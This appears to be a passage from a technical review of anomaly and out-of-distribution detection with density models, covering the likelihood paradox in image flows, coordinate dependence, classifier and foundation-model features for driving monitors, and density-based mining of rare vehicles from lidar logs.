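*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) suggests that house numbers similarly lie in a region of an image model with high density but little probability. It proposes testing whether an input lies in the typical set, the region where the log-likelihood is close to its average for the distribution. The test flags inputs whose log-likelihood is either too high or too low. In the Gaussian example, the log-likelihoods of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the test would easily flag an input at the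 Gaussian's mean.

Trained flows do not fit this picture. Choi and colleagues expected Glow to map CIFAR-10 images to a shell of radius 55.4, but the average radii for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, were between 42 and 54. When they scored images by distance from the expected shell, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.744, up from 0.075 with plain likelihood. But it was only 0.229 for CelebA and 0.123 for ImageNet, both below chance and worse than plain likelihood. The 2019 paper also reports that its own test gave drastically different results across models for the same pair of datasets.

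Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. The mean of the Gaussian looks highly unusual in its distance from the centre, which is 0 instead of about 55.4, but the average of its 3,072 values looks ordinary, because that average is close to 0 for nearly every sample.

The typical-set test can still be useful against overly simple inputs, such as a blank frame, but it can't catch an anomaly whose likelihood is average. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, a 2020 paper that generalised the test, found that its version worked well on the earlier benchmarks. It concluded that the failures of plain likelihood alone do not prove that the models fit badly.

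### Bad fit or rare but dense

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to poorly fitted models. If an image of a house number could never appear among CIFAR-10 photographs, its true density would be zero, and any model that gave it a high density would be wrong.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates how such errors arise by fitting a single Gaussian to data that do not follow a bell curve. If half the values lie close to −1 and half close to 1, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are no data. The paper adds that engineers choose between models by their likelihood on held-out normal data, which does not measure the density they assign elsewhere.

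Choi and colleagues found more evidence of estimation error. They trained five Glow models from different starting values, took the average log-likelihood of each image and subtracted the variance across the models. This score, called the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.075 to 1.00 and for CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. The likelihood of a house number evidently depended on chance differences in training. Nalisnick and colleagues had gained nothing from averaging five models because the average discards the variation between them. The success of WAIC puzzled Choi and colleagues because, in a simple Gaussian test, it failed to detect anomalies near the centre of the distribution, just as plain likelihood did.

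However, a better fit might not remove the paradox. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that Zhang and colleagues assume the two kinds of image never overlap. Adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its true density nonzero for every image.

In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a Glow model trained on SVHN gave its test images of house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, and one trained on CIFAR-10 gave its test photographs about 3.46. Suppose that each model describes its own dataset exactly, and that a new training set contains 1 house number for every 999 CIFAR-10 photographs. The rarity of the house numbers lowers the density of each by a factor of 1,000, which adds about 10 bits per image, or 0.003 bits per dimension over 3,072 values. The house numbers would get about 2.06 bits per dimension and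 the photographs about 3.46, so a perfect model of this training set would still give the rare house numbers a far higher density than the common photographs.

Le Lan and Dinh show the same thing with a constructed example of single pixels. About 1 pixel in 1,000 is white, and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume of the black ones, so their density is equally high. A density threshold flags neither, although a person would notice the white pixels at once.

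Even a perfect density over pixels measures how tightly images are packed in pixel space, which can hide how rarely a type of object occurs. This matters both for mining data for rare events and for raising alarms.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Recording the logarithm of a truck's length instead of the length itself can reverse a density ranking, and the same can happen with distances. Suppose a dataset gives the distance x to each object ahead, with a density of 0.05 per metre at 10 metres and 0.01 per metre at 40 metres. The object at 40 metres looks rarer. Now suppose another engineer records 1/x, which is proportional to the shift that a stereo camera measures between its two images. To convert the density, we divide it by the rate at which 1/x changes with x. That rate is 1/x² in size, so we multiply the density by x²:

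at 10 metres: 0.05 × 10² = 5

at 40 metres: 0.01 × 40² = 16

The object at 10 metres now looks rarer, even though both densities are correct and both engineers have the same information. The probability of finding an object between two given distances is the same, but it is spread over an interval of a different length.

Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can make every point equally dense. For example, if an engineer replaces vehicle length with its percentile, every vehicle has a density of exactly 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any of them. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that for almost any desired ranking, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density produce it. The construction changes only one coordinate, replacing it with the integral of p(x)/s(x) along it, where p(x) is the original density and s(x) is the desired one.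 The new coordinate changes at the rate p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by that rate gives s(x).

A flow maps its data to a Gaussian, but fixing the distribution's shape in this way does not determine which points are central. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a reversible map can swap a normal point with an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

Li and colleagues point out that likelihoods also depend on the level of detail a model captures. If a dataset contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat, a model of breeds would rate each dog as 100 times rarer than each cat, which is useless for finding animals that are neither.

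Le Lan and Dinh admit that engineers seldom distort their inputs to defeat a detector. Their proofs imply that choosing the measurements is part of designing the detector, and that more data or a better model can't make up for a bad choice. The proofs don't show that density will fail on a particular set of measurements. Camera images already reflect many of these choices, including the sensor's response, contrast processing and the method of shrinking the image. Moving from pixels to learned features is another such choice.

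### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

A likelihood ratio compares the density model p with a second model of general background, p_background, giving the rareness score log p_background(x) − log p(x). A plain wall has a high likelihood under both models, so the effect of its simplicity largely cancels out. Like the ideal ratio of anomaly density to normal density, this ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Zhang and Wischik regard it as a principled method, not merely a patch.

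Choosing the background is difficult because it amounts to guessing how the anomalies are distributed. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance without some assumption about the anomalies, and even plain likelihood implicitly treats them as uniformly distributed.

In 2019, Serrà and colleagues proposed correcting for image complexity by using an ordinary file compressor as the background model. Their score is the number of bits that the density model implies for an image minus the number that a compressor such as PNG needs, and a higher score means a rarer image. Suppose the model implies 10,600 bits for a photograph and 7,300 for a house number, while the compressor needs 18,000 and 13,000. The scores are −7,400 and −5,700, so the house number now looks rarer. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this score is also a likelihood ratio, because every compressor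 implies a distribution in which files that compress well are more probable.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares both corrections with plain likelihood, using a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST as the density model. The figures are AUROCs.

| Anomalies | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
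| MNIST (digits) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| NotMNIST (printed letters) | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.909 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

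Both corrections fix the well-known failure on digits but create new failures. The complexity correction misses noise because noise is hard to compress, so it subtracts many bits from the score of an image to which the model had correctly assigned a low likelihood. On average over these eight tests, it does worse than plain likelihood. The likelihood ratio does better on average but barely beats chance on SVHN, which plain likelihood detects almost perfectly. An engineer who tested only on the digits would have picked the complexity correction, so corrections need testing on complicated anomalies as well as simple ones.

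### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon instead raise the entropy of the anomalies. As a first check, they added Gaussian noise to SVHN images but not to CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This isn't possible in a real monitor, because we don't know in advance which images are anomalies.

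Their method therefore adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training images. It uses a network pretrained on a large image collection to compute features for all the normal training images, then stores them. For each new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the image's features and any stored features, and adds noise with a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, where the constant α sets the overall strength. If α is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.005 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.04 for one with a similarity of 0.6. The flow then scores the noisy image. Kim and Yoon report that normal images received higher likelihoods than anomalies across ten pairs of datasets, including pairs on which plain likelihood already worked.

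The flow worked about as well when it was given only the noise, without the image. It can't have recognised anything in those inputs, so it was in effect measuring the strength of the noise, which the similarity score had already set. The method may be a useful detector, but most of its information about what is unfamiliar seems to come from the pretrained network. An engineer considering it should check whether the similarity score alone works as well, since the flow would then be unnecessary.

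### Larger models and shorter inputs

Improving the density model does not necessarily remove the paradox. Li and colleagues trained Real NVP models of several sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the lowest likelihood on unseen faces detected poorly. Detection improved at first as this likelihood rose, but the models with the highest likelihood were worse detectors than some with lower likelihood.

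Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Normal values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model of the normal data is centred on 0 and gives an AUROC of 0.855. It assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although anomalies are far more common near 2. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity makes it a very poor description of the data, but it then ranks larger values as rarer, which raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible here.

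The same conflict appeared in a Gaussian mixture that Li and colleagues fitted to features of ImageNet photographs. As they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction, the likelihood of normal images fell, but detection of new kinds of object steadily improved. A team therefore can't pick the best detector by comparing likelihoods on held-out normal data alone, and also needs examples of the anomalies it wants to detect.

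The paradox seems much less common when the input is a short list of measurements, like a row in a spreadsheet. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection benchmarks. The flow's plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods compared. It ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on only 6%.

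Kim and colleagues give two reasons. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 features, compared with 3,072 values for even a small colour image, so differences in spread add up over fewer dimensions. The features are also less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels, so local structure has less influence on the flow.

The word "rarely" in their title depends partly on how they define the paradox. They count a case only if enough other methods outperform the flow and each of those methods does so by more than a set margin. One method that is only slightly better can therefore exclude a case, even if others outperform the flow by a wide margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and 7 of the 13 other methods did better, but the case did not count because one of them was better by only 0.0002. The average AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this definition.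 However, they chose each method's settings to maximise that average, which a user without labelled anomalies can't do.

Kim and colleagues also tested ten sets of features that pretrained networks had computed from images and text. The flow reached an AUROC of 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features, but only 0.584 on SVHN features and 0.501 on features from film reviews. The other methods also did poorly on the last two, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.58. Using fewer dimensions may avoid the paradox, but a density model can't detect an anomaly if its inputs don't distinguish that anomaly from normal data.

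## Choosing the features in which density is measured

An engineer can fit the same density models to an image's features instead of its pixels. These features are a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that a trained network computes from the image. This can change the results greatly. When fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, the flow model Glow had an AUROC of only 0.075 for detecting house numbers. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted Glow to a classifier's features of the same photographs and got 0.961.

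How well the density of normal data detects anomalies on its own depends on the coordinates in which it is measured, and a classifier's features are often better coordinates than pixels. Training pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and much of the local pixel structure that dominates an image likelihood drops out. The features also have fewer dimensions, with 512 for the ResNet-18 classifier in this experiment against 3,072 pixel values. In theory, features would have no advantage if the density of the anomalies were also known, because the network computes them from the pixels and the best pixel test would be at least as good as the best feature test.

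How tightly the classes cluster seems to matter a lot. Cook and colleagues fitted flows to the features of 80 networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on close-up pictures of textures. The AUROC correlated with tightness at 0.72. Tightness barely correlated with the network's accuracy (−0.02), so the most accurate classifier isn't necessarily the best source of features.

### Which network, which layer and how much of the image

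The obvious source of features is the perception or planning network already running in the car. Its features need no extra computation, and its outputs depend on them, so unusual features give information about the system that does the driving. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds such a monitor on VAD, a network that predicts the car's own path, using both its image features and its bird's-eye-view features, which describe the surroundings as if from above.

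The alternative is to take the features from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for general use. Keser and colleagues favour this option partly because a supplier may not give access to the inside of its perception network. A separate model also stays the same when the perception network is retrained, and is less likely to have the same blind spots. But it needs its own computing time and may react to differences that have no effect on the perception network.

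Most detectors use the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. It contains everything the classifier uses for its decision, but may have lost details that earlier layers held. For one of their networks, Keser and colleagues joined the features of the last three layers to combine several scales. That network gave their best results, but because the benchmark compares whole networks, it's hard to tell how much the extra layers contributed.

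The engineer also has to decide whether to score the whole image or one object at a time. A whole-image score can detect fog or a foreign city, but a small object may hardly affect it. A standard ResNet divides a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel image into 2,048 cells and averages their features, so a crate that covers six cells contributes 0.3% of the result. Scoring the features of a single object avoids this dilution, so it suits the search for rare vehicles. But it requires a detector to find the object first, and it leaves out most of the scene.

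Keser and colleagues defend the whole-image score for monitoring. They argue that if one part of an image is unfamiliar, other parts probably are too, so the system should treat the entire image with caution. A monitor that judges every pixel separately also has far more opportunities for false alarms.

### Dimension reduction and normalization

Density is easier to estimate in fewer dimensions. Reducing 512 features to 128, for example, cuts the number of distinct entries in a full covariance matrix from 131,328 to 8,256. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and keeps 128 of them. It then fits a mixture of 32 to 64 Gaussians, each modeled without correlations between the remaining features, to 90% of the training scenes and uses the other 10% for calibration.

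PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it can discard the direction in which an anomaly stands out. Suppose normal images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An anomaly that differs from the mean only by 1 unit in the second direction is ten standard deviations out, but it looks average if PCA keeps only the first. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) explains that the detector ViM addresses this by measuring how much of a feature list lies outside the retained directions and combining that with the class scores.

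Two operations are called normalization. The first, standardization, gives each feature a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It matters for nearest neighbours, because a feature with a large numerical spread would otherwise dominate the distance. It doesn't change the ranking from a single fitted Gaussian, which already corrects for the spread of each feature.

The second scales each image's feature list to length 1. To see why this can help, write a classifier's scores as

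y = Wᵀz = ‖z‖ (Wᵀẑ)

Here z is the feature vector, ‖z‖ its length, ẑ the vector scaled to length 1, and W the weights of the final layer. The direction ẑ determines which class gets the highest score, while a greater length makes the classifier more confident. A clear photograph of a cat may have an unusually long feature vector, so a density model fitted to the unscaled features would rate it as rare. Cook and colleagues tested how scaling the features to length 1 affected their flows, with results given as AUROCs.

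| Network and training data | Anomalies | Original length | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.856 | 0.965 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (photographs of 100 other classes) | 0.577 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Textures | 0.870 | 0.982 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.498 | 0.818 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 0.589 | 0.725 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Textures | 0.879 | 0.929 |
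| Swin-T, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 0.796 | 0.770 |

Scaling gives large gains for the two ResNets. The gains are small for Swin-T, a transformer, and its detection of unfamiliar scenes got slightly worse. Pasarkar and Dieng cite a 2025 finding by Mueller and Hein that scaling also makes Gaussian detectors more reliable across network designs. Scaling is a sensible default, but it still needs checking on the network in question.

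Even with scaled features, Cook and colleagues' flows detected some anomalies much better than others. On ResNet-50 features, the flow scored 0.982 on textures, compared with 0.904 for the best competing method, ReAct, which limits extreme feature values and then scores the classifier's outputs. On iNaturalist, however, the flow scored 0.818 and ReAct scored 0.964. On Swin-T features, the flow came first on three of the four test sets.

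Training the flow for longer made it a worse detector. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 0.961 after one pass through the training data to 0.844 after about a thousand. The best stopping point came long before the loss on held-out normal images began to rise, and it varied with the anomalies, so a team can't find it from normal data alone. Cook and colleagues stopped after one pass in all their main experiments.

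### A diffusion model on classifier features

Järve and colleagues wanted to know whether likelihood fails as a score in general or only on pixels. They chose a diffusion model, one of the strongest density estimators available, so that a poor result would be harder to blame on a weak model. They trained it on standardized ResNet-18 features and compared it with other detectors that used the same network.

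Their benchmark divides anomalies into near-OOD, which resemble the training images, and far-OOD, which differ more obviously. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group includes digits, house numbers and textures. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are again AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
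|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, exact likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Diffusion model, base term only | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Gaussian without correlations | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10 the exact likelihood performs almost as well as nearest neighbours. It detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, so the paradox seen on pixels does not occur. On ImageNet-200 it is barely better than chance for near-OOD images and does worse than the plain Gaussian.

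Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or badly tuned. They may be right. The features can't be the main problem, since nearest neighbours reached 0.816 and 0.932 with them. The relative Mahalanobis distance also did well, at 0.826 and 0.881. It is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the data as a whole, which makes it a likelihood ratio applied to features.

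The "base term only" row uses the first term of the flow formula without the correction for how the path stretches space, so its score is no longer the density of the features. This score still beat the exact likelihood in all four columns, though it did slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Järve and colleagues note that diffusion models learn the noisier stages first, so the score became useful earlier in training than the exact likelihood.

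The diffusion model needs much more computing time than the Gaussian models. For ImageNet-200, training it took about 1,130 minutes (almost 19 hours) on a data-centre graphics card. Fitting the Gaussian mixture took about 7.5 minutes on a laptop processor, and fitting the plain Gaussian took less than one. Scoring with the diffusion model also takes a lot of computation, because each of the solver's 50 steps evaluates the network four times, for a total of 200 evaluations per image.

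Pasarkar and Dieng try to avoid both a density model and nearest-neighbour search. Their score measures how much a new image would increase the diversity of each class's features, and they approximate it by storing only one main direction per class. They report that the score often matches or beats the best existing detectors, even when computed from 1% of the training data. These results give a team with ordinary classifier features little reason to start with a diffusion model.

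### Foundation-model features on driving images

Keser and colleagues ran the most relevant test for driving. They extracted features with the image encoders of four foundation models: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINO and DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and Grounding DINO, trained to find objects described in text. They fitted several scoring methods, including a Gaussian mixture and a Real NVP flow, to the features of Cityscapes training images, and used the Cityscapes validation images as normal test data.

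The anomalous images fall into three groups. The first contains unfamiliar objects, either real road hazards recorded in German cities (from the Lost and Found dataset) or artificial objects added to Cityscapes scenes. The second shows familiar streets in fog, rain, snow, glare or darkness. In the third, both the objects and the surroundings change, as in street scenes from India.

The table compares features from different networks. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the FPR95, which is the share of anomalous images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. This definition treats normal images as the positive class.

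| Features and score | Lost and Found | Painted-in objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial raindrops on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B), flow | 0.95, 16% | 0.99, 2% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 2% |
| ImageNet classifier (Swin-B), flow | 0.86, 44% | 0.91, 53% | 0.92, 35% | 0.99, 5% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50), flow | 0.82, 52% | 0.92, 57% | 0.86, 53% | 0.95, 16% |
| ImageNet classifier (ResNet-50), flow | 0.75, 63% | 0.87, 74% | 0.93, 25% | 0.97, 12% |
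| Cityscapes segmentation network (ResNet-50), nearest neighbours | 0.68, 78% | 0.49, 91% | 0.57, 88% | 0.42, 94% |

The first two rows use the same network design with different training, and Grounding DINO does better on every test, with its largest advantage on objects. With the ResNet-50 design, CLIP is better at detecting objects, but the ordinary ImageNet classifier is better at detecting fog and rain. The segmentation network does worst, although its row uses a different score, so the comparison isn't exact.

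The best density model depends on the features. On the painted-in objects, Grounding DINO's features gave an AUROC of 0.99 with a flow but only 0.76 with a Gaussian mixture. On Lost and Found, the largest CLIP ResNet did better with the mixture (0.94) than with the flow (0.88). An engineer who chooses a density model before comparing features could easily miss the best pair.

Real weather was harder to detect than artificial weather. ACDC is a dataset that pairs photographs taken in bad weather or darkness with clear ones from the same places. On this dataset, Grounding DINO with a flow missed 35% of the rain images, which mostly show wet roads without drops on the lens. It missed between 2% and 8% of the images in each of the other conditions. It also missed 36% of images with light artificial fog.

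Almost every foundation model separated Indian streets from Cityscapes with near-perfect scores, but the images differ in camera, road layout and traffic, so the test doesn't show that a monitor would detect one strange object on a German street. The same doubt applies less strongly to Lost and Found, which comes from a different set of recordings than the normal images. Even a small autoencoder trained only on Cityscapes reached an AUROC of 0.77 on it, perhaps by picking up differences between the recordings.

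Keser and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts mistakes. They ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images and kept only the quarter with the highest likelihood. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Likelihood therefore carries some information about errors, but the improvement was small given that three quarters of the images were discarded. A threshold that accepted 95% of Cityscapes images would have rejected almost all the Indian ones, including those the network segmented best.

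The extra network is fast enough to be practical. On a data-centre graphics card, Grounding DINO's larger image encoder processed about 16 full-resolution images a second, and CLIP's ResNet-50 about 64. A car with several cameras and a weaker processor would need to shrink the images or skip frames, as Keser and colleagues suggest.

### When the anomaly is missing from the features

Li and colleagues object to measuring density in a classifier's features at all. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart, and its training doesn't require it to preserve whatever distinguishes them from things it has never encountered. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance.

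A density model gives identical scores to inputs with identical features, so it cannot detect a difference that the features leave out. For example, a network that only has to recognise lorries might give a lorry with a badly secured load the same features as any other lorry. The network would classify the lorry correctly, but the monitor would miss the reason to keep a greater distance.

To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both normal images and anomalies. They call it an oracle because a real detector wouldn't have the anomalies in advance. If even the oracle can't tell the two apart, they conclude that the features don't contain the necessary information. A more flexible classifier might still find a difference, so the oracle only estimates the limit of what can be detected from the features.

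The second part of the objection applies even when the features contain the necessary information. Only a few directions in feature space may separate a given anomaly from normal data, and ordinary variation in the other directions can hide the difference. Li and colleagues applied PCA to normal and anomalous images together and chose the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers they tested, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

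The useful directions also depend on the type of anomaly. For one transformer, 32 directions were chosen for detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They improved detection of those objects but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images much worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only normal data. On the transformers, they improved little on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and sometimes did worse.

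Showing the network some anomalies during training helps only if later ones resemble them. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A driving system trained with any set of known hazards would have the same difficulty with hazards unlike them.

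Broad pretraining partly solves this problem. A network trained on many kinds of object has to preserve more distinctions, which is consistent with Grounding DINO's advantage over an ImageNet classifier of the same design. Li and colleagues also found that larger models and more data generally improved detection. But progress was slow on ImageNet-OOD, where the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest DINOv2 model. Practical detectors did worse than the oracle because irrelevant directions in the feature space still interfered with detection.

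Breadth alone doesn't guarantee good features for driving either. DINOv2's training images included Cityscapes and ACDC, yet a flow using features from its largest version missed 46% of the Lost and Found images, against 16% with Grounding DINO's features. It also missed 54% of the images with dense artificial fog, possibly because DINOv2's features change little with the weather. Such features help a perception network recognise a pedestrian in fog, but they make the fog itself harder for a monitor to detect.

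The oracle can help a team decide what to change. Suppose a density score misses debris in a test set. If a linear classifier trained on the same features can separate the debris from normal images, the team should try another density model, normalization or choice of directions. If the classifier fails too, the team probably needs a different layer, a closer crop or another network. The result applies only to the debris in the test set, so the team has to repeat the check for each kind of anomaly it cares about.

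## Mining driving logs for rare objects to label

Given features for each detected object, a density model can rank the objects in a driving log so that annotators know which to label first. Jiang and colleagues developed a full procedure for vehicles in lidar recordings. It starts with a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one, and ends with a retrained detector.

### From detected objects to labelled tracks

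The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a 3D object detector on the labelled recordings.
2. Run the detector on all the recordings. For each box it predicts, take the part of its bird's-eye-view feature map inside the box and keep the highest value of each feature.
3. Use PCA to reduce each object's features to 10 numbers, then standardize them.
4. Fit a normalizing flow to these lists of 10 numbers and use it to give every object a rareness score.
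5. Send the rarest objects to human annotators, who label each one for as long as it stays in view.
6. Let a stronger model label everything else.
7. Retrain the detector on the human and automatic labels together.

The flow takes only 10 numbers per object, so it can be small. Jiang and colleagues stacked four FFJORD layers, each with a network of four hidden layers of 64 units. The likelihood paradox appeared with much longer inputs, made up of thousands of pixel values.

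The paper does not specify whether the flow is trained only on labelled objects or also on unlabelled ones, and the choice can affect which objects get labelled. If a new three-wheeled delivery van appeared 500 times in the unlabelled logs but never in the labelled data, a flow trained only on labelled objects would probably rank it as rare, while one trained on both might rate it as fairly common, and the van would stay unlabelled.

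Annotators label objects as tracks because their tools make it cheaper to follow one object through a whole clip than to label it frame by frame. A team that bought labels for every object in a clip would also pay to label all the parked cars around a single unusual trailer.

Selection therefore proceeds track by track. A person checks whether the detection with the highest rareness score is a real object. If it is, the person labels its whole track, and the program deletes all other detections that overlap that track. Without this deletion, a trailer that stays in view for 200 frames could take up the first 200 places in the list. The process repeats until the number of labelled tracks reaches the budget.

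One high-scoring frame is enough to select a track. Suppose a van scores 2 in 199 frames and 30 in the one frame where a passing bus cuts its box in half, while a flatbed trailer scores 20 in all 200 frames. The van gets labelled first, although its average score is only 2.1. Ranking tracks by average score would put the trailer first. Jiang and colleagues averaged over the track when they displayed the rarest objects in the dataset, and a team with noisy detections might prefer to do the same for mining.

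The selection method also does nothing to avoid picking similar objects. If forty similar trailers are parked along one street, all forty tracks may rank near the top, although labeling the last thirty would probably improve the detector very little.

If annotators label only the trailer in a clip, the detector learns to treat the other forty vehicles as background. To prevent this, the automatic labeller labels the rest. It processes five frames at once, compared with one for the ordinary detector, then links its boxes into tracks and refines them. It was trained on the same labelled recordings as the detector, so it needs no additional human work. Where an automatic track overlaps a human one, the program keeps the human one.

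### Separating rare objects from hard ones

Jiang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no density model. They trained five detectors of the same design from different starting values and recorded each one's confidence score for every object, using 0 if it missed the object. The variance of the five scores measures disagreement between the detectors. It is 0.14 for a trailer with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and 0.004 for a saloon car with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8.

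Detectors disagree about hard objects as well as rare ones, and more labels help little with the hard ones. The method therefore drops every object that has 200 or fewer lidar points or is at least 50 metres away, then ranks the rest by disagreement. The point limit is 10 for pedestrians, who return far fewer points than vehicles.

This crude filter would discard an overturned caravan 60 metres ahead. But the caravan will often pass the filter a second or two later, when the car is closer, and one frame is enough to select its track. The filter also works on a density ranking, a combination that Jiang and colleagues tested too.

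### What the labels bought on the Waymo Open Dataset

The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 clips of 20 seconds each. Jiang and colleagues took its training clips, kept the labels for a random 10% and hid the rest. Each method could then reveal the labels of 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those hidden.

They used vehicles whose box had a longest side of more than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones. The table shows how many of these each method found and how well the retrained detector performed. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true box share at least half of their combined volume. For all these rows, the ordinary detector labelled the remaining vehicles, without the stronger automatic labeller.

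| Basis for choosing tracks | Large vehicles among the 1,268 | AP, all vehicles | AP, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra human labels | – | 0.854 | 0.350 |
| Random choice | 2.6% (33) | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Detector disagreement | 13.7% (174) | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% (312) | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Density | 30.6% (388) | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| Largest predicted boxes | not reported | 0.865 | 0.498 |

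To find 388 large vehicles by random selection, annotators would have had to label about 14,900 tracks, nearly twelve times as many as they did. The extra examples raised AP for large vehicles from 0.355 to 0.483.

Plain disagreement found five times as many large vehicles as random choice, but the detector got no better at detecting them. Presumably many were too distant or too well hidden to be much use for training. Removing the hard objects raised AP for large vehicles to 0.478. Jiang and colleagues also used the hidden labels to pick the tracks that the detector handled worst, which no real team could do. This gave an AP of 0.341, lower than with no extra labels. These two results are the paper's best evidence that a team should look for rare objects and not just for its detector's mistakes.

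The paper's abstract reports a larger figure, an improvement of 30.97% for rare objects. This is the relative gain from an AP of 0.4359 to 0.5709, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. The lower AP comes from a detector trained with automatic labels but without rare example mining. The higher one comes from a density ranking with the hard objects removed, combined with the stronger automatic labeller. The paper's chart lists both detectors at 13% labelled data, but the detailed results don't include the lower-scoring one. The closest entry there, the automatic labeller with 10% labelled data and no mined tracks, has an AP of 0.419 on large vehicles. The gain over that entry is 36%, but part of it may come from having 1,268 more labelled tracks. The rise from 0.355 to 0.483 better isolates the effect of density, because both detectors had the same number of human-labelled tracks and neither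 used the stronger automatic labeller.

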